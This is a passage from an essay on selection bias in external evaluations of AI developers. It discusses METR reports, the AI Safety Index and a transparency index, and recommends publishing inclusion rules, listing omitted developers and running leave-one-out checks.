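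Disclosed redactions are better than silent ones. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers can't check that evidence, but they know it is missing and can give the conclusions less weight.

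METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. Twelve were partnerships, all with OpenAI or Anthropic. The three without company involvement covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen. In this list, a comparison between developers that worked with METR and developers that didn't is also a comparison between American closed models and Chinese open-weight ones.

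### Who gets the scrutiny

Developers that share information give critics more to examine. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and it gave METR further non-public material about it. In its original review, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. A rival that published no such argument could not have received that criticism, even if its models were riskier.

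OpenAI was the only company in the AI Safety Index to disclose how its external tests related to its internal use of a model. The index criticised OpenAI because the outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. Other companies may do the same or worse. Similarly, a company that has never made a safety pledge can't be criticised for weakening one.

A company can appear to have a clean record because little is reported about it. On governance, some of the index's reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. A company with no whistleblowing channel and few journalists watching it might well have no reported cases even if retaliation had occurred. Developers left out of the index get even less scrutiny from it.

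Openness has rewards. The companies that answered the institute's survey ranked highest, and IBM got good publicity from its score of 95. After Wan and colleagues sent developers their initial scores, the developers corrected or added to the record, and scores rose by 9.7 points on average. A small developer with good practices gets none of these benefits if nobody includes it, and potential customers may never learn that it is safer than a famous rival.

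Scoring developers that refuse to take part makes refusing less attractive. Wan and colleagues scored six such companies, using an AI agent to help search public documents. The agent found extra information on an average of 13 indicators per company but missed information on eight, and people had to check its results. The method suits a transparency index because silence is part of what the index measures. In a safety index, a company that discloses nothing could have bad practices or good ones that it keeps private, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling which.

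Giving outside evaluators wider access would reduce the imbalance further. In October 2026, Anthropic said it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If only the most open companies keep that pledge, they will continue to receive most of the criticism.

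### How to report omissions

An evaluator should publish the inclusion rule before seeing any results, with a date and enough detail for someone else to apply it. For example, the rule could be "We will test the best publicly available model from every developer with a model in the top 20 of this leaderboard on 1 March." Exceptions are fine if the evaluator gives reasons for them, as the Future of Life Institute did for DeepSeek.

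The published results should list every developer that met the rule but has no result, with the reason. "Declined", "did not reply", "too expensive", "no access in our country" and "withdrew after seeing its results" have very different implications. If an agreement prevents the evaluator from naming a developer that withdrew, the evaluator can still give the number of withdrawals, which would let readers calculate a range.

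The evaluator can also repeat each main calculation without each developer in turn. For the two indices, this gives:

| Average | All developers | Lowest and highest with one left out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, all nine | 1.27 | 1.10 to 1.39 |
| AI Safety Index, five US companies | 1.78 | 1.57 to 2.07 |
| AI Safety Index, three Chinese companies | 0.74 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| AI Safety Index, one European company | 0.33 | No result |
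| Transparency index, all 13 | 40.7 | 36.2 to 42.9 |

The American companies' lead over the Chinese ones remains whichever single company is left out. The score for Europe depends entirely on Mistral, so it supports conclusions only about Mistral.

The evaluator should leave out whole developers instead of single models, because related models are not independent evidence. In a related check, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) measured how far ten models agreed with each other, then repeated the calculation with only one model from each of eight developers and got similar results. Checks like these show how much a result depends on the developers included, but they can't show how an absent one would have scored, so worst-case bounds are still necessary.

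Including another developer costs money and staff time, so evaluators should consider whether the result could change their conclusion. In the example with ten developers, each extra test narrows the range by 10 points. If the claim is that most of the ten pass, testing the other three is unnecessary because six have already passed. If the claim is that at least 80% pass, one more test can't settle it, because two of the three remaining developers would have to pass. The evaluator needs two more tests, and a third if those two give different results. An evaluator who can't run them can still report that six of the seven developers tested passed, and name the three that weren't tested.
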